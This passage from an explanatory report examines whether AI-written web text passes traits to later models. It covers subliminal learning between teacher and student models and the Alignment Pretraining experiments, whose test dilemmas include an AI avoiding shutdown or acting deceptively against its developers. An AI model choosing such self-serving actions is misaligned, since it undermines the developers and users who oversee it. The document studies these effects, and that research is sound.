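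*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports experiments with base models in which transfer didn't require the teacher and student to have the same starting parameters, training corpus, model size or architecture. Some of these experiments use "soft labels", which give the student the teacher's probabilities as well as its chosen tokens. Ordinary web pages don't include those probabilities.

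*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for the weaker transfer between models. A steering vector is a direction that researchers can add to a model's internal activity to bring out a trait. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers seems to teach the student such a direction, part of which is specific to one model. Traits that researchers couldn't bring out by steering, such as a preference for raccoons, didn't transfer either.

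The effect also depends heavily on the system prompt and the training method. Nief and colleagues taught Qwen a preference for wolves, which it initially named in 8.9 percent of its answers. When they trained it with Qwen's default system prompt, the best setting raised this rate to 50.4 percent in tests with the same prompt, but only to 12.9 percent in tests with no system prompt. When the prompt in both training and testing called the model ChatGPT, the rate reached 97.9 percent. They found no transfer when they trained all of the model's parameters instead of a small add-on (LoRA), and concluded that the phenomenon is an artifact of LoRA. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* contradicts this as a general claim, because it reports transfer in a fully fine-tuned 160-million-parameter model.

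These results suggest that the hidden route is weak but possible for web text. Developers pretrain a new model from random parameters that it doesn't share with the chatbots that wrote the web's AI text. Those chatbots also come from different companies and run with different prompts, so many of their peculiarities should cancel out. Traits that most chatbots share, probably including eager helpfulness, wouldn't cancel out.

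Two situations come closer to the experiments. A developer may update an existing model on a recent crawl that contains text from chatbots built on that model. A developer may also fine-tune a base model on answers from an earlier assistant built on the same base, and all of that text can come from one teacher.

Ordinary prose may also carry traits better than numbers do. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different model families through natural language. It also cites work by Shah and colleagues in which natural language influenced a different model more readily than numbers did. Much of what a model inherits from the web needs no hidden signal. AI pages, for example, are noticeably more positive than human ones, and a model can learn that tone by predicting the words.

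### Text about how AI systems behave

Web text can also shape a model by describing what AI systems do. If most stories about AI involve deception, a model that predicts text may predict deception when the prompt identifies it as an AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens.

One model trained on ordinary data, most of it from the web. For another, the team used a list of blocked terms to remove text that mentioned AI, about 9 percent of the data. The other two trained on the ordinary data plus about 1 percent synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and stories. AI systems behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's. Each test question described a dilemma, such as whether to avoid being shut down, and offered two actions. An answer counted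 as "misaligned" if the model chose the action that served the AI's own ends against its developers' or users' wishes.

The synthetic documents covered the dilemmas in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The team wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, to see whether any effect would generalise to them.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned answers, covered questions | Misaligned answers, other questions |
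|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| 1% bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| 1% good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about good behaviour changed answers a lot, even on dilemmas they didn't cover, while documents about bad behaviour added only 6 points on the questions they covered and nothing on the others. Judging by the second row, one reason may be that the ordinary data already contained plenty of text about dangerous AI.

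Removing text about AI from a corpus of natural web text is one way to test whether that text affects a model's disposition. It tests the effect of the text's subject rather than its author, since people wrote nearly all the discussion of AI in the corpus. AI-written pages would push a later model's disposition in one direction or the other depending on how they portray AI. Pages in which chatbots describe themselves as helpful and safe might even improve it.

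In each question, the model chooses between two actions, and choosing the better one is much easier than behaving well over a long task. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind, because each run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours.

### Whether post-training overwrites inherited traits

Many people would object that inherited traits don't matter much, because developers train their models to behave well after pretraining. If this post-training replaces what a model learned from the web, users never see those traits.

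Tice and colleagues tested this by giving all four models the same post-training. The models were trained on two passes over 2.15 million example conversations, 150,000 of them about safety, and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, 34 percent of the ordinary model's answers to the covered questions were misaligned, down from 45 percent before post-training. For the model trained on text about good AI behaviour, the figure was 9 percent. The gap between the two models narrowed from 36 points to 25, so roughly two-thirds of the benefit remained.

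The harm did not persist in the same way. After post-training, the model trained on documents about bad behaviour was better aligned than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to target in post-training. But when they added the negative documents later in pretraining, some models stayed more misaligned after post-training.

Timing also matters for contaminated crawls. Documents had the largest effect on the base models near the end of training, when half a billion tokens were enough. A developer who updates an old model with recent web pages would likewise add the pages with the most AI text last.

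The objection is therefore partly right. Post-training changes a model a lot, and leading developers do far more of it than Tice and colleagues did, using methods the team left out, such as reinforcement learning. The difference that remains after post-training could be much smaller in a commercial model, but it could also be larger. Tice and colleagues cite Ji and colleagues (2025), who found that models tended to revert to behaviour from pretraining, more strongly as models and datasets grew.

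Post-training also mostly corrects what its examples cover. The safety examples in this experiment concerned misuse, such as dangerous requests, and the model with the best pretraining became slightly worse on questions about deception and power-seeking. There is also no obvious reason why training a model to refuse dangerous requests would stop it from assuming that female attorneys are paralegals. Developers have to know about an inherited trait and test for it before they can reliably remove it through post-training.

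### How close the evidence comes to web text

The best evidence from a realistic training mixture concerns how models expect AI systems to behave. Tice and colleagues used hundreds of billions of tokens and a synthetic share of 1 percent, which one subject could plausibly reach on the web. But they wrote the synthetic documents to change the answers to particular questions. Nobody selects ordinary chatbot pages for that purpose, so those pages probably have a weaker effect.

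The evidence for inherited gender and political bias is direct, but it comes from small models fine-tuned on one kind of text. In the synthetic runs where bias grew from a mixed starting point, no more than half of that text was human. The evidence shows that bias can grow over generations, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that even a little balanced human text can hold it back, but it doesn't measure how fast bias would grow in models trained on a filtered crawl. The evidence for inherited hidden preferences is even less like web training, since it comes mainly from student models trained only on one teacher's output.

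The evidence on honesty is indirect. MASK shows that accuracy can improve without honesty improving, so good factual scores can't rule out a decline in honesty. Some of the questions from Tice and colleagues involve deception, but choosing an honest action in a described dilemma is different from telling the truth under pressure. The results make it plausible that text about honest or dishonest AI could affect a model's honesty, but they don't measure whether it does.

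Researchers could test whether AI-generated web text makes later models less honest by pretraining one model on a recent crawl and another on the same crawl without its AI pages, then giving both the same post-training. They could then take questions that both models answer correctly when asked neutrally, and compare how often each model contradicts its own answers under pressure to lie. The models would need post-training because such pressure only makes sense for a model that follows instructions.
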